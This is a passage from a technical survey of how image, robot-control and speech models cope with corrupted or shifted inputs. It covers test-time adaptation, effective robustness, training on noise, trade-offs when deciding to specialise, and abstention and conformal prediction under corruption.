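$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,b)] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(b,b')].$$

It is zero when the two sets have the same distribution, and grows as pictures resemble their own set more than the other.

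In one experiment, Wang used CIFAR-100 with 80 known classes and 20 new ones, and added Gaussian noise of severity 5 to a quarter of the pool. The next table shows how accuracy depended on the corruption used in training.

| Corruption used in training | Whole pool | Noisy pictures, known classes | Noisy pictures, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier method) | 50.7% | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| Blur | 57.8% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
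| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 58.9% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Random type and severity for each picture | 65.3% | 34.5% | 32.5% |
| Random type for each picture, severity 5 | 68.9% | 48.0% | 39.3% |
| Robust-GCD's choice | 69.7% | 58.5% | 36.8% |

Robust-GCD identified the exact type and severity, so it did as well as a system given that information from the start. Compared with choosing types at random from the list, identification added 10.5 points on noisy pictures of known classes and 16.4 points on foggy ones. It made little difference for the new classes. A wrong match was much worse than a random mixture, so a developer who doubts the identification would do better to train on many types. All these figures come from single training runs.

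Across five datasets, Robust-GCD recovered 43% to 96% of the accuracy the earlier method lost when a quarter of the pool was corrupted.

*No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026) applies a similar idea to smart glasses. The system predicts a mixture of corruptions, generates pictures with that mixture and adapts the model to them. The test mixtures all belong to the set used to train the predictor, so the experiment doesn't test the system on unfamiliar corruptions.

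### Corruptions outside the library

Wang left glass blur out of Robust-GCD's library to find out what happens when no entry matches the corruption. On CIFAR-100, the system chose the mildest brightness change, which barely alters a picture. Accuracy on blurred pictures of known classes was 2.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.0% on a set of bird photographs.

When even the best library match is far from the flagged pictures, Robust-GCD builds a new corruption from adjustable blur, distortion, noise and colour changes, and tunes these to match the pictures more closely. This raised accuracy on the blurred birds from 0.0% to 47.8%, but on CIFAR-100 only from 2.6% to 4.6%.

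Wang measures the remaining discrepancy in units of the discrepancy between two clean sets. The constructed corruption was 6 units above that level for the birds and 15 for CIFAR-100. A developer can calculate this figure without labels, and so could notice a poor match. But two cases are too few to set a threshold, and Wang leaves when to trust a constructed corruption to future work.

The library also doesn't cover pools with two corruptions, since each entry is a single type. When half of the corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures had Gaussian noise and half had defocus blur, accuracy on the corrupted pictures of known classes was 28.1% with the best library entry and 42.8% with a constructed mixture of two corruptions.

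### Mild corruptions and small batches

Adaptation can lower accuracy when the corruption is mild. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, each method did worse than the unadapted network in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast. The losses were small. On the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.1 points and recomputing the statistics lost 0.8.

Small batches are a bigger problem because they give poor estimates of means and variances. Batches of 32 were still large enough in the same study, where Tent averaged 83.8% with 32 pictures and 85.1% with 128, compared with 68.5% for the unadapted network. *Family Matters* (2025), which used a different method, reports that batches of one or two pictures could push the error on some corruptions close to that of random guessing, while batches of three or more gave errors in a similar range.

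For vision-language models, *CAMA* (2026) uses shrinkage, which pulls an estimate made from few examples towards a more stable value, much as Schneider and colleagues' formula does. This raised accuracy by 7.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, 21.0 on CIFAR-100-C and 11.2 on ImageNet-C with batches of four, and by 0.5, 11.5 and 7.4 points respectively with batches of 16.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) tests methods that update the model after every image. In one of its ImageNet-C tests, Tent's accuracy was 69.8% on brightness but 1.5% on fog, and averaged 24.1%. ReCAP, a newer method, averaged 46.9%.

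Even a large batch can give misleading statistics if all its pictures belong to one class. If a camera records only stop signs, the features that distinguish a stop sign have a high average in that batch, and normalisation subtracts that average. A diversity term such as Mummadi and colleagues' can make this worse, because it assumes that all classes are equally common. The term needs realistic class frequencies, which a developer may not know.

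### Mixed and changing corruptions

Recomputed statistics describe a batch as a whole, so they help little when its images have different corruptions. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruption types and severities of ImageNet-C, adaptation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

If the source of each picture is known, computing separate statistics for each source can avoid the problem. *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (2026) does this for vehicles that share what their cameras detect, since one may have a dirty lens while another drives through fog. In that study, methods that update the network by gradients were unstable with the detectors tested. For batches from a single source, *MixTTA* (2026) corrects features with the current batch's statistics and reports that this still works when the batch contains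 several corruptions.

Gradual change is easier to adapt to. Sun and colleagues steadily increased the noise in a stream of images, and their online method's error rose more slowly than a fixed network's. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested abrupt changes with a stream of 256 batches that switched between six severe corruptions every 32 batches. Tent, which kept its updates throughout, had an accuracy of 74.4% on Gaussian noise the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned.

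### Collapse over long streams

A network can reduce the entropy of its predictions to almost zero by giving the same confident answer to every picture. Mummadi and colleagues found signs of this when they ran Tent through the ImageNet-C pictures five times. Average accuracy at severity 5 fell from 46.4% after the first pass to 39.9% after the fifth, and accuracy on low-contrast pictures fell from 27.5% to 1.3%. Adding a diversity term and freezing the top layers raised Tent's average after five passes to 47.8%.

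The model did not collapse this way on the CIFAR-10 stream, but that stream had only 256 batches. The ImageNet run made five passes through 50,000 pictures in batches of 64, which is about 3,900 updates, or roughly 15 times as many. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes to CIFAR-10's ten, so the model's initial predictions are more often wrong. The stable CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that a camera could adapt for months without collapsing.

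*The Batch Size Can Be One* proposes a way to detect collapse. The method stores one item per class and periodically reclassifies these items with the current network. It then calculates the largest share of the items that the network assigns to any single class, which should be close to 0.1% with 1,000 classes. If this share grows too large, the method resets the network.

### Hostile inputs

An attacker who can submit pictures to an adapting network may be able to affect its answers to other people's pictures. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in ordinary pictures, and an attacker supplies 10 pictures in a batch of 100, each with a value of 10. The batch mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 3.1. Normalizing with these statistics shifts the ordinary pictures' values and shrinks their spread to about a third of normal, although nobody has altered those pictures.

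Real attackers may not control features so precisely. Blending in the training statistics weakens their influence, and Sun and colleagues' standard version restores the original layers after each picture, so an attacker's picture can't affect later predictions. But this also prevents the network from learning from a corruption that persists. A system that keeps its updates needs some other protection, such as separate statistics for each user or monitoring with a fallback to the original network.

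## From artificial corruptions to real conditions

Software produced most of the corruptions in the experiments so far by altering finished pictures. Software fog leaves the objects and camera angle unchanged, whereas pictures taken on a real foggy day may also differ from the training pictures in their objects and camera angles. A natural distribution shift is a difference between sets of unaltered pictures, for example pictures from different countries or cameras. For a developer who cannot list future shifts, simulated tests are useful only if robustness to simulated shifts carries over to natural ones.

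### Effective robustness

As with the mean corruption error, a network can score better on shifted pictures simply because it is a better classifier. To separate this effect from robustness, Taori and colleagues measured the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet networks on standard test pictures and on shifted ones. Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well, so they fitted a curve $\beta$ that gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is its accuracy beyond that expectation:

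$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose network A correctly classifies 80% of standard pictures and 75% of shifted pictures, while network B correctly classifies 90% and 76%. Suppose also that ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy usually reach 68% on the shifted pictures, and those with 90% standard accuracy usually reach 80%. A's effective robustness is 75 − 68 = 7 points, and B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points, although B is more accurate on both sets.

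A training method can have high effective robustness and still lower accuracy on shifted pictures. Suppose A is a modified version of an ordinary network that had 88% standard and 77% shifted accuracy. The modification then lowered shifted accuracy by two points. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

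### Two conflicting studies

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 networks on seven natural test sets and on many simulated corruptions and attacks. One natural set, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test pictures. Others contain video frames or objects in varied scenes.

Most robustness methods had little or no effective robustness on these sets. Training on much more data was the main exception, but its benefits were small and inconsistent. One network trained with 300 million extra pictures lost 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while an ordinary network of the same standard accuracy would lose about 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million pictures did slightly worse than expected.

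Robustness to simulated corruptions was also a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two kinds of effective robustness was 0.24, so one accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial attacks and that on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

Adversarial training did produce effective robustness in one kind of test, which scores each network on the frame it handles worst in a short stretch of video. On one video set, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected, but those based on ResNet-50 were still 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

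In the paper that introduced DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with different pictures. Besides the renditions in ImageNet-R, they collected 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for object names together with the word "blurry". The table gives the percentage error rates of ResNet-50 networks. The clean pictures are ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R.

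| Training | Clean | Renditions | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Ten times as many labelled pictures | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial, limit 4/255 | 25.1 | 68.6 | 74 | 71.6 |

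Every method that reduced errors on simulated blur also reduced them on real blur, but by less. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error rate by 20 points on simulated blur and 7 on real blur. For the network trained on more labelled pictures, the reductions were 6 and 3.9 points. With 1,000 real pictures, each error rate is uncertain by about three points either way, so the small differences between methods mean little.

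The adversarially trained network shows why a small drop in accuracy can be misleading. Its error rose by 43.5 points from clean pictures to renditions, the smallest increase in the table, but it had the highest error on both.

The benefits of augmentation did not extend to other natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from pictures of North American storefronts. The ordinary network's error was 27.2% on new pictures from the same region and 56.7% on pictures from France, where the buildings look different. AugMix lowered the error on the French pictures only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On photographs of clothing with changed size, viewpoint, zoom or obstruction, the gains mostly matched those on ordinary test pictures.

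### Similarity between simulated and real damage

The two groups disagree less about the measurements than about what to conclude from them. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R, and report that DeepAugment combined with AugMix gained 11.2 points of effective robustness on it. Better clean accuracy can't explain this gain, since the network's clean error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. The two groups differ in their choice of natural test sets.

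Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when the real damage looks like the simulated damage. They did not test this on natural pictures, but the blur and storefront results fit it. AugMix overlays copies of a picture, which can look like blur, but none of its changes resemble the French architecture in the storefront pictures.

Renditions are harder to explain this way, because AugMix does not produce anything like embroidery or origami. Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose that ordinary networks rely too much on natural textures, and that varied augmentation reduces this reliance by distorting the textures.

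The minimal sample distance can't test the suggestion directly, because computing it requires a clean original of each corrupted image, and a photograph that was blurred when it was taken has no clean original.

All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so their error rates don't show how current image models perform. Later models have trained on far larger and more varied datasets, which is the one approach that Taori and colleagues found broadly helpful. But the recent gains in *SwordBench* and *LAION-C* are on artificial distortions, and the dispute is about whether such gains carry over to real conditions.

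### Choosing corruptions that predict natural robustness

If similarity matters, a benchmark with many kinds of corruption should predict natural robustness better than one dominated by noise and blur. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this as follows:

1. They computed the overlapping score for every pair among 40 simulated corruptions.
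2. They grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap. This gave six categories, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and spatial changes.
3. They generated thousands of small benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from chosen categories.
4. For 21 networks, they compared the average accuracy drop on each benchmark with the drop on five natural test sets.

The next table gives the average correlation between the two drops.

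| Categories | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

For a given number of corruptions, covering more categories raised the correlation. The correlation also fell, from 0.740 to as low as 0.680, when Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in the 12-corruption benchmarks so that some categories had many more than others. Two older benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (which uses sequences of slightly altered pictures), had average correlations of at most 0.702. Six well-chosen corruptions predicted natural robustness about as well as the 15 in ImageNet-C. Because the correlations come from only 21 networks, differences of a few hundredths are uncertain.

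The exception was ImageNetV2. Both older benchmarks had correlations above 0.85 with it, compared with 0.785 for the largest new benchmarks. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 on the same pictures, but the two studies used different measures and different networks. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which can depend on how good a classifier is in general, whereas Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, which removes what standard accuracy predicts.

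### Nineteen methods across different shifts

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 training methods by training more than 85,000 networks on six datasets. Four of the datasets show simple objects, one contains medical images of cells from several hospitals, and one contains wildlife photographs from several locations. Each picture has a label and another attribute, such as the hospital. In the training data, this attribute was correlated with the label, had very unevenly distributed values, or lacked some values. A hospital missing from the training data corresponds to a corruption type that the network did not see in training.

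Pretraining on ImageNet and the standard ImageNet augmentation did best overall when attribute values were missing. But other methods beat pretraining on both real-world datasets. On the medical images, augmentation and a method that trains the network's features not to reveal which hospital an image came from both worked better. On the wildlife photographs, changing the architecture worked best.

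The same augmentation could help on one dataset and hurt on another. For example, random colour changes lowered accuracy on the medical images but were essential on two of the object datasets. Wiles and colleagues argue that augmentation helps when it imitates an attribute that actually varies. Where no simple formula can do this, they recommend learning the change from examples, much as Robey and colleagues did for snow. Learned augmentation worked best when the attribute was correlated with the label, and it remained useful with small training sets, where hand-designed augmentation did poorly. JTT, recomputing batch-normalisation statistics and most domain-generalisation methods gave limited or no improvement.

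No method was best everywhere, and knowing the dataset was not enough to choose one. Wiles and colleagues therefore recommend focusing on cases where developers know something about the shift, and designing algorithms that can use that knowledge. Their own comparison used some knowledge of the shift, because for missing values in the two real-world datasets they chose each method's settings with labelled pictures from outside the training distribution.

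### A walking robot with a damaged depth sensor

Some robots plan their steps from a depth image, which gives the distance to each point in view. A mistake can make such a robot fall, and its next image then depends on where it has moved. Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, trained simulated four-legged robots to cross ramps, gaps, hurdles and steps with four kinds of sensor damage:

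- Flying pixels give 10% of the pixels random depths.
- Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently.
- Patchy dropout removes depth readings from up to 20% of the image, in patches that change over time.
- A simulated hanging vine puts a strip across the view in 20% of frames.

They trained one controller with each kind of damage and tested all four under every kind, at the highest severity. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached all eight checkpoints.

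| Damage in training | Clean | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Patchy dropout | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 9.3 | 37.3 | 4.4 | 38.1 |
| Flying pixels | 91.1 | **87.0** | 84.0 | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.0 | 66.3 | **86.3** | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| Patchy dropout | 77.9 | 35.6 | 72.1 | **69.2** | 41.3 |
| Vine | 88.3 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 3.5 | **83.0** |

The controllers succeeded in an average of 81.4% of runs with the kind of damage they had trained on (in bold) and 37.4% with the other three kinds. The average aware-agnostic gap, where the missing knowledge is the type of damage, is therefore 44 points. Compared with training without damage, training on a different kind of damage gave only about a quarter of the improvement that training on the same kind gave.

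Transfer was strongest between flying pixels and Gaussian noise, which both disturb individual pixels across the image. Training on flying pixels gave nearly the full benefit under Gaussian noise, but training on Gaussian noise left a gap of 20.7 points under flying pixels. Training with the vine lowered success under the other three kinds of damage, compared with training on clean images.

Kirdwichai and colleagues then changed the controller's design instead of its training images. Their system, REDACT, divides the depth image into 24 cells. The network predicts a summary of the whole image from each cell, and the controller ignores cells whose predictions differ from the median of the others by more than a threshold. The developers set this threshold using clean images, so they need no examples of damage. The network also has a different image encoder and is trained with some cells missing.

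When trained without any damage, REDACT succeeded in 91.2% of runs with flying pixels and 93.0% with Gaussian noise, more than the earlier design achieved even after training on those kinds of damage. It succeeded in 47.6% of runs with dropout and 65.7% with the vine, and adding the matching kind of damage to its training raised these rates to 95.0% and 96.2%. The better design therefore made knowledge of the damage unnecessary for pixel noise, but that knowledge still helped with dropout and the vine.

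The rule for ignoring cells explains only part of this. It raised success with the vine from 39.0% to 65.7%, but it couldn't distinguish images with Gaussian noise from clean ones, because the noise affects all cells alike. Robustness to pixel noise came mainly from the new encoder.

A real robot with REDACT crossed hurdles with unfamiliar pillars beside them in all five attempts, while two earlier systems failed in all five of theirs. None of the three had trained on damaged images. At each of two forest sites, the robot with REDACT crossed logs in seven of ten attempts. Vegetation interfered with its depth readings at one site. Image damage does not represent physical difficulties such as wet or uneven ground, and some of the trouble in these trials came from slipping on smooth logs and tripping over roots. The team did not test the earlier systems on the logs, for fear of damaging the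 robot, so the forest trials do not measure REDACT's advantage over them.

### Masked training and noisy tests in sound and video

A system that receives both sound and video can rely more on one when the other is damaged. Meng and Wei (2026), in *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception*, built a network, GIML, that estimates the damage to each input and weights the inputs accordingly. If the estimates for sound and video are $\hat\eta_a$ and $\hat\eta_v$, the weight of the sound is

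$$w_a = \frac{2\,\hat\eta_v^2}{\hat\eta_a^2+\hat\eta_v^2},$$

and the weight of the video follows by swapping the two. With estimates of 0.1 for sound and 0.3 for video, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2.

They trained GIML and two earlier methods on clean and masked inputs (masking sets part of the data to zero), then tested them with Gaussian noise. The tasks were recognising emotions in acted clips (CREMA-D) and recognising actions (Kinetics-Sounds). The table gives accuracy when both inputs are equally damaged.

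| Method | CREMA-D: clean | Half masked | Gaussian noise | Kinetics-Sounds: clean | Half masked | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMDC | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.9% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 42.6% |
| T2DR | 67.9% | 62.7% | 35.8% | 62.7% | 60.3% | 36.1% |
| GIML | 74.2% | 67.8% | 54.1% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 58.3% |

GIML lost 20.1 and 11.6 points under Gaussian noise, which was unfamiliar from training, but this was less than either alternative lost. An unfamiliar severity of masking reduced its accuracy far less. When Meng and Wei trained GIML on lighter and heavier masks but not on half-masked inputs, its accuracy on half-masked inputs fell by only 1.6 points on CREMA-D and 0.4 on Kinetics-Sounds.

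No network in the comparison trained on Gaussian noise, so the losses under that noise are not aware-agnostic gaps. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, but the weighting clearly failed in one case. On CREMA-D, GIML reached 62.4% with noisy video alone and only 54.1% with noisy sound added, so ignoring the sound would have been better.

### Speech in unfamiliar noise

For speech, developers can distinguish between knowing the exact recordings of background noise and knowing only the general type of noise. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, trained 40 networks of different designs and sizes to recognise one-second commands. They added engine noise, gunshots and explosions to the training speech. They tested the networks with the same recordings, with new recordings of the same types, and with noise from MUSAN,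 a separate public collection. The speech was about three times as powerful as the noise.

The table gives the lowest error rate that any network reached in each test.

| Training | No added noise | Same recordings | Same types, new recordings | MUSAN noise | New speakers (Common Voice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2.7% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| Noisy speech | 2.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |

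These results come from the best networks only, so they make transfer to MUSAN look easier than it typically was. Across all 40 networks, Baranger and Maison found an average combined gain in clean and noisy accuracy of about 16 points with the same recordings, 15 with new recordings of the same types, and 1 with MUSAN. Knowing the type of noise therefore helped a typical network much more than having the exact recordings did.

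Noise training also nearly doubled the lowest error on new speakers. Combining noise training with features from HuBERT, a network pretrained on speech, lowered that error to 2.0% and gave errors of 5.3% to 6.8% in the three noisy tests.

Large pretrained speech models gain less from noise training, and the wrong noise can make them worse. *NOPE-HYPE* (Patel, Behera and Sharma, 2026) fine-tuned two such models, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, to translate spoken English into Hindi text. The next table gives word error rates, which are high partly because a correct translation can use different words from the reference.

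| Noise in fine-tuning | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 43.2% |
| Gaussian | 62.7% | 44.7% |
| Pink (stronger at low frequencies) | 57.0% | 43.1% |
| Recordings from 12 real environments | 55.6% | 42.9% |
| Simulated from those recordings | 55.5% | 42.2% |

Real noise lowered the error by only 1.6 and 0.3 points. These differences may be due to chance, since repeated runs in another of the paper's experiments had a standard deviation of up to 2.6 points. Gaussian noise raised Whisper's error by 5.5 points, about twice the largest standard deviation.

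The simulator first creates noise with the same average spectrum as a real recording, then adds changes in loudness, sudden sounds and background talk. SeamlessM4T's error on noisy speech was 46.5% with the spectrum alone and 44.6% with the full simulation. Yin and colleagues' noise likewise matched the spectrum of fog but did not prepare networks for fog.

When noise is hard to predict, training on varied noise can help. In *SimClass* (2025), a study of classroom speech recognition, training on a whole noise collection worked notably better than training only on its recordings of adult chatter, even though the collection included cars and traffic. Training on the whole collection also worked as well as training on noise simulated specifically for classrooms.

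Current speech systems also have difficulty with reverberation (echo from the walls of a room). Tests of the transcription system in *REMORA* (2026), a voice-operated memory assistant, found that mild reverberation impaired transcription as much as substantial added noise. Simulating echoes in training does not reliably help. When Patel and colleagues tried it, SeamlessM4T's error rose from 45.9% to 48.0% on noisy speech and from 43.7% to 45.4% on clean speech. They attribute the increases to a mismatch between the echoes in training and testing.

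## Deploying a model when future shifts cannot be listed

Training a model for one corruption can reduce its accuracy on other inputs, as echo training did on clean speech. A developer therefore has to weigh the likely benefit against that loss before knowing which inputs the model will receive.

### When to specialise

Suppose that a specialist is $a$ points more accurate than a general model on the expected corruption and $b$ points less accurate on everything else. If the expected corruption makes up a share $p$ of the inputs, the specialist's average advantage is

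$$p\,a - (1-p)\,b, \qquad\text{which is positive when}\qquad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

When gains and losses are equal, the specialist performs better overall if the expected corruption makes up more than half of the inputs. If the loss is four times the gain, that share must exceed 80%.

Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results give a realistic example, with their Gaussian-noise model as the specialist and AutoAugment as the general model. On shot noise, the specialist reached 92.33% and AutoAugment 78.34%, so the specialist's lead $a$ is 14.0 points. On low contrast, they reached 57.03% and 95.26%, so its deficit $b$ is 38.2 points. If these are the only two corruptions, noise training gives higher average accuracy only when noisy pictures make up more than 38.2/52.2, or about 73%, of the total.

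The threshold depends heavily on what the remaining pictures are like.

| Pictures other than shot noise | AutoAugment's lead on them | Share of shot noise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.2 | 19% |
| Equal mix of the 12 corruptions that are not noise | 5.8 | 29% |
| Fog | 22.7 | 62% |
| Low contrast | 38.2 | 73% |

How precisely the developer has predicted the noise also matters. On impulse noise, the noise-trained network was 2.5 points less accurate than AutoAugment. Over an equal mix of shot, speckle and impulse noise, its advantage over AutoAugment shrinks to 7.3 points, and the threshold against low contrast rises to 84%.

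The rule treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on a low-contrast picture does three times as much harm as one on a noisy picture, the developer should multiply $b$ by three, which raises the threshold from 73% to 89%. If a single bad failure is unacceptable, the lowest accuracy on any corruption may be a better guide than the average. This lowest accuracy was 57.0% for noise training and 70.7% for AutoAugment.

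A developer may not know $p$ either. If noise could make up anywhere from 60% to 85% of the pictures, noise training could average anywhere from 6.9 points worse than AutoAugment to 6.2 points better. With no estimate of $p$, the developer can use minimax regret, which picks the option with the smaller worst-case shortfall against the alternative. Noise training could be 38.2 points worse than AutoAugment, and AutoAugment could be 14.0 points worse than noise training, so AutoAugment is the safer choice.

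Pictures can also have both noise and low contrast, and a model's accuracy on each alone does not determine its accuracy on both together. A third model may also make the choice unnecessary. For example, all-but-one training did well on both shot noise and contrast, though it used a separate network for each.

The loss $b$ is the hardest quantity to determine. The developer can't measure it for a corruption that nobody has thought of, and so has to estimate it from other corruptions that were absent from training.

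### Splitting tests by corruption type

To estimate robustness to unknown corruptions, developers need to divide the corruption types, and not only the pictures, into training, validation and test sets.

Holding out one corruption type at a time is often too easy a test, because most types in the standard benchmarks have a close relative. Holding out a whole family is harder. With four families, a developer can train on two, choose settings on the third and test on the fourth, then rotate the roles until every family has been used for testing. The final model can still train on all four, since the rotation has already provided an estimate of how well the training method works on a new family. The standard family names are only a rough guide to similarity. Glass blur resembles noise more than it resembles other blurs, so groups based on the overlapping score or on feature distance should give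 a more realistic test.

*ReLATE* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter protocol for models that match drone photographs to satellite images. The researchers train, select and tune every model on clean pictures only. The test pictures have 27 kinds of damage at three severities, and eight of the kinds combine several corruptions. The model receives no information about the type or severity. The corrupted pictures come from a fixed, stored set, so chance differences in the damage cannot favour one method. The researchers chose this protocol because developers cannot list all future types, severities and combinations. It suits comparisons between designs, but a developer who intends to train on some corruptions will learn more from a test that divides the corruption types between training and testing.

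The number of corruption types in a test limits what it can show, however many pictures the test contains. Suppose a model would fail on a share $q$ of all the types that could occur, and the test types are a random sample of them. The chance that the model passes on all $n$ test types is $(1-q)^n$. With 15 types, this chance is 5% when $q$ is 18%, so a perfect record cannot rule out failure on nearly a fifth of all types. With 27 types, the chance is 5% when $q$ is 10.5%. Simulated corruptions are not a random sample of real ones, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

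Results for each corruption type, including the worst, show weaknesses that an average hides. The next table gives Yin and colleagues' accuracies on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Clean | Average over 15 corruptions | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 77.3% | 54.3% (impulse noise) |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 82.9% | 57.0% (contrast) |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 81.0% | 68.8% (impulse noise) |
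| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 86.1% | 70.7% (pixelation) |

Adversarial training has a lower average than noise training, but its worst result is 11.8 points better. The choice of average also matters. Yin and colleagues calculated a mean corruption error relative to the ordinary network, which scores 100. Noise training scored 98 because its gains on noise barely outweighed the large relative increases in error on fog and contrast.

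Yin and colleagues also warn against overfitting to the held-out corruptions. A team can overfit without training on them, by trying many methods and keeping the one that scores best. Those corruptions then serve as a validation set, and the team needs new ones for its next test. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar for a similar reason. Yin and colleagues expect benchmarks to keep changing and urge researchers to look for the new weaknesses that each method introduces.

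### Declining to answer

A model that passes these tests may still meet a corruption that they did not cover. It can avoid some errors by declining to answer, which researchers call selective classification. The system gives every picture a score $g(x)$, often just the probability of the most likely class, and answers only if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Its selective risk is the error rate among the pictures it answers:

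$$P\big(f(x) \neq y \,\big|\, g(x) \ge \tau\big).$$

A higher threshold usually lowers this risk but leaves more pictures unanswered.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) describes an established way to choose the threshold using labelled calibration pictures and a binomial confidence interval. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance accepts 600 calibration pictures and six of the answers are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, and the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2%. This bound holds for new pictures from the same distribution as the calibration set, so a bound calculated from clean pictures does not apply to foggy ones.

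A system can also measure how far a picture's internal features lie from those of the training pictures. In principle, this could catch unfamiliar pictures that the network is wrongly confident about. But *ShiftGuard* notes that in large comparisons of uncertainty measures, simple confidence scores have been hard to beat when the classifier is well trained.

False alarms are a problem for any such detector when unfamiliar pictures are rare. If 1% of pictures are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones, only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

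Detection is easier when a corruption persists. A detector that flags 5% of ordinary pictures will flag five in a batch of 100, give or take two. If fog raises the rate to 20%, the detector will flag about 20, which is a clear signal even though it misses most foggy pictures. Successive video frames resemble one another, so it takes more than 100 frames from a camera to provide equally strong evidence.

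### How confidence holds up under unseen corruptions

Abstention requires the network to be less confident when it is wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares real confidence scores with a perfect ranking, which would place every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If a network classifies 70% of pictures correctly, a perfect ranking lets it answer those 70% without error. If it answers 80% of the pictures, its accuracy on them is 87.5%.

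*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) includes tests on CIFAR-10-C at all five severities and on cancer images from a hospital system absent from training. As the shift grew stronger, the real scores fell further short of the perfect ranking, so abstention became less effective just as errors became more common. Rescaling brought the network's confidence closer to its accuracy but did not help the system choose which images to classify. Combining several separately trained networks helped because it changed the ranking.

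Conformal prediction also represents uncertainty, by returning a set of possible labels. The threshold for including a label is set on calibration pictures so that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The share of sets that contain the correct label is called the coverage. As with selective risk, the guarantee fails when the test distribution differs from the calibration distribution.

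*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) used clean pictures for calibration and pictures from ImageNet-C for testing. When no label met the threshold, the set was empty, which amounts to abstaining. The first two columns of percentages below are from the paper, and the last is derived from them.

| Corruption and severity | Empty sets | Coverage, all pictures | Coverage, non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
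| Brightness, 3 | 6.3% | 84.1% | 89.8% |
| Brightness, 5 | 10.3% | 74.6% | 83.2% |
| Contrast, 3 | 17.1% | 60.0% | 72.4% |
| Contrast, 5 | 75.7% | 5.3% | 21.8% |
| Defocus blur, 3 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| Defocus blur, 5 | 49.7% | 22.9% | 45.5% |
| Elastic distortion, 3 | 11.2% | 70.6% | 79.5% |
| Elastic distortion, 5 | 16.4% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

At very low contrast, the system abstained on three quarters of the pictures, which prevented many errors, although most of the sets it did give were wrong. Strong elastic distortion is more dangerous because the system abstained on only 16.4% of pictures, and about two thirds of the sets it gave for the rest lacked the correct label.

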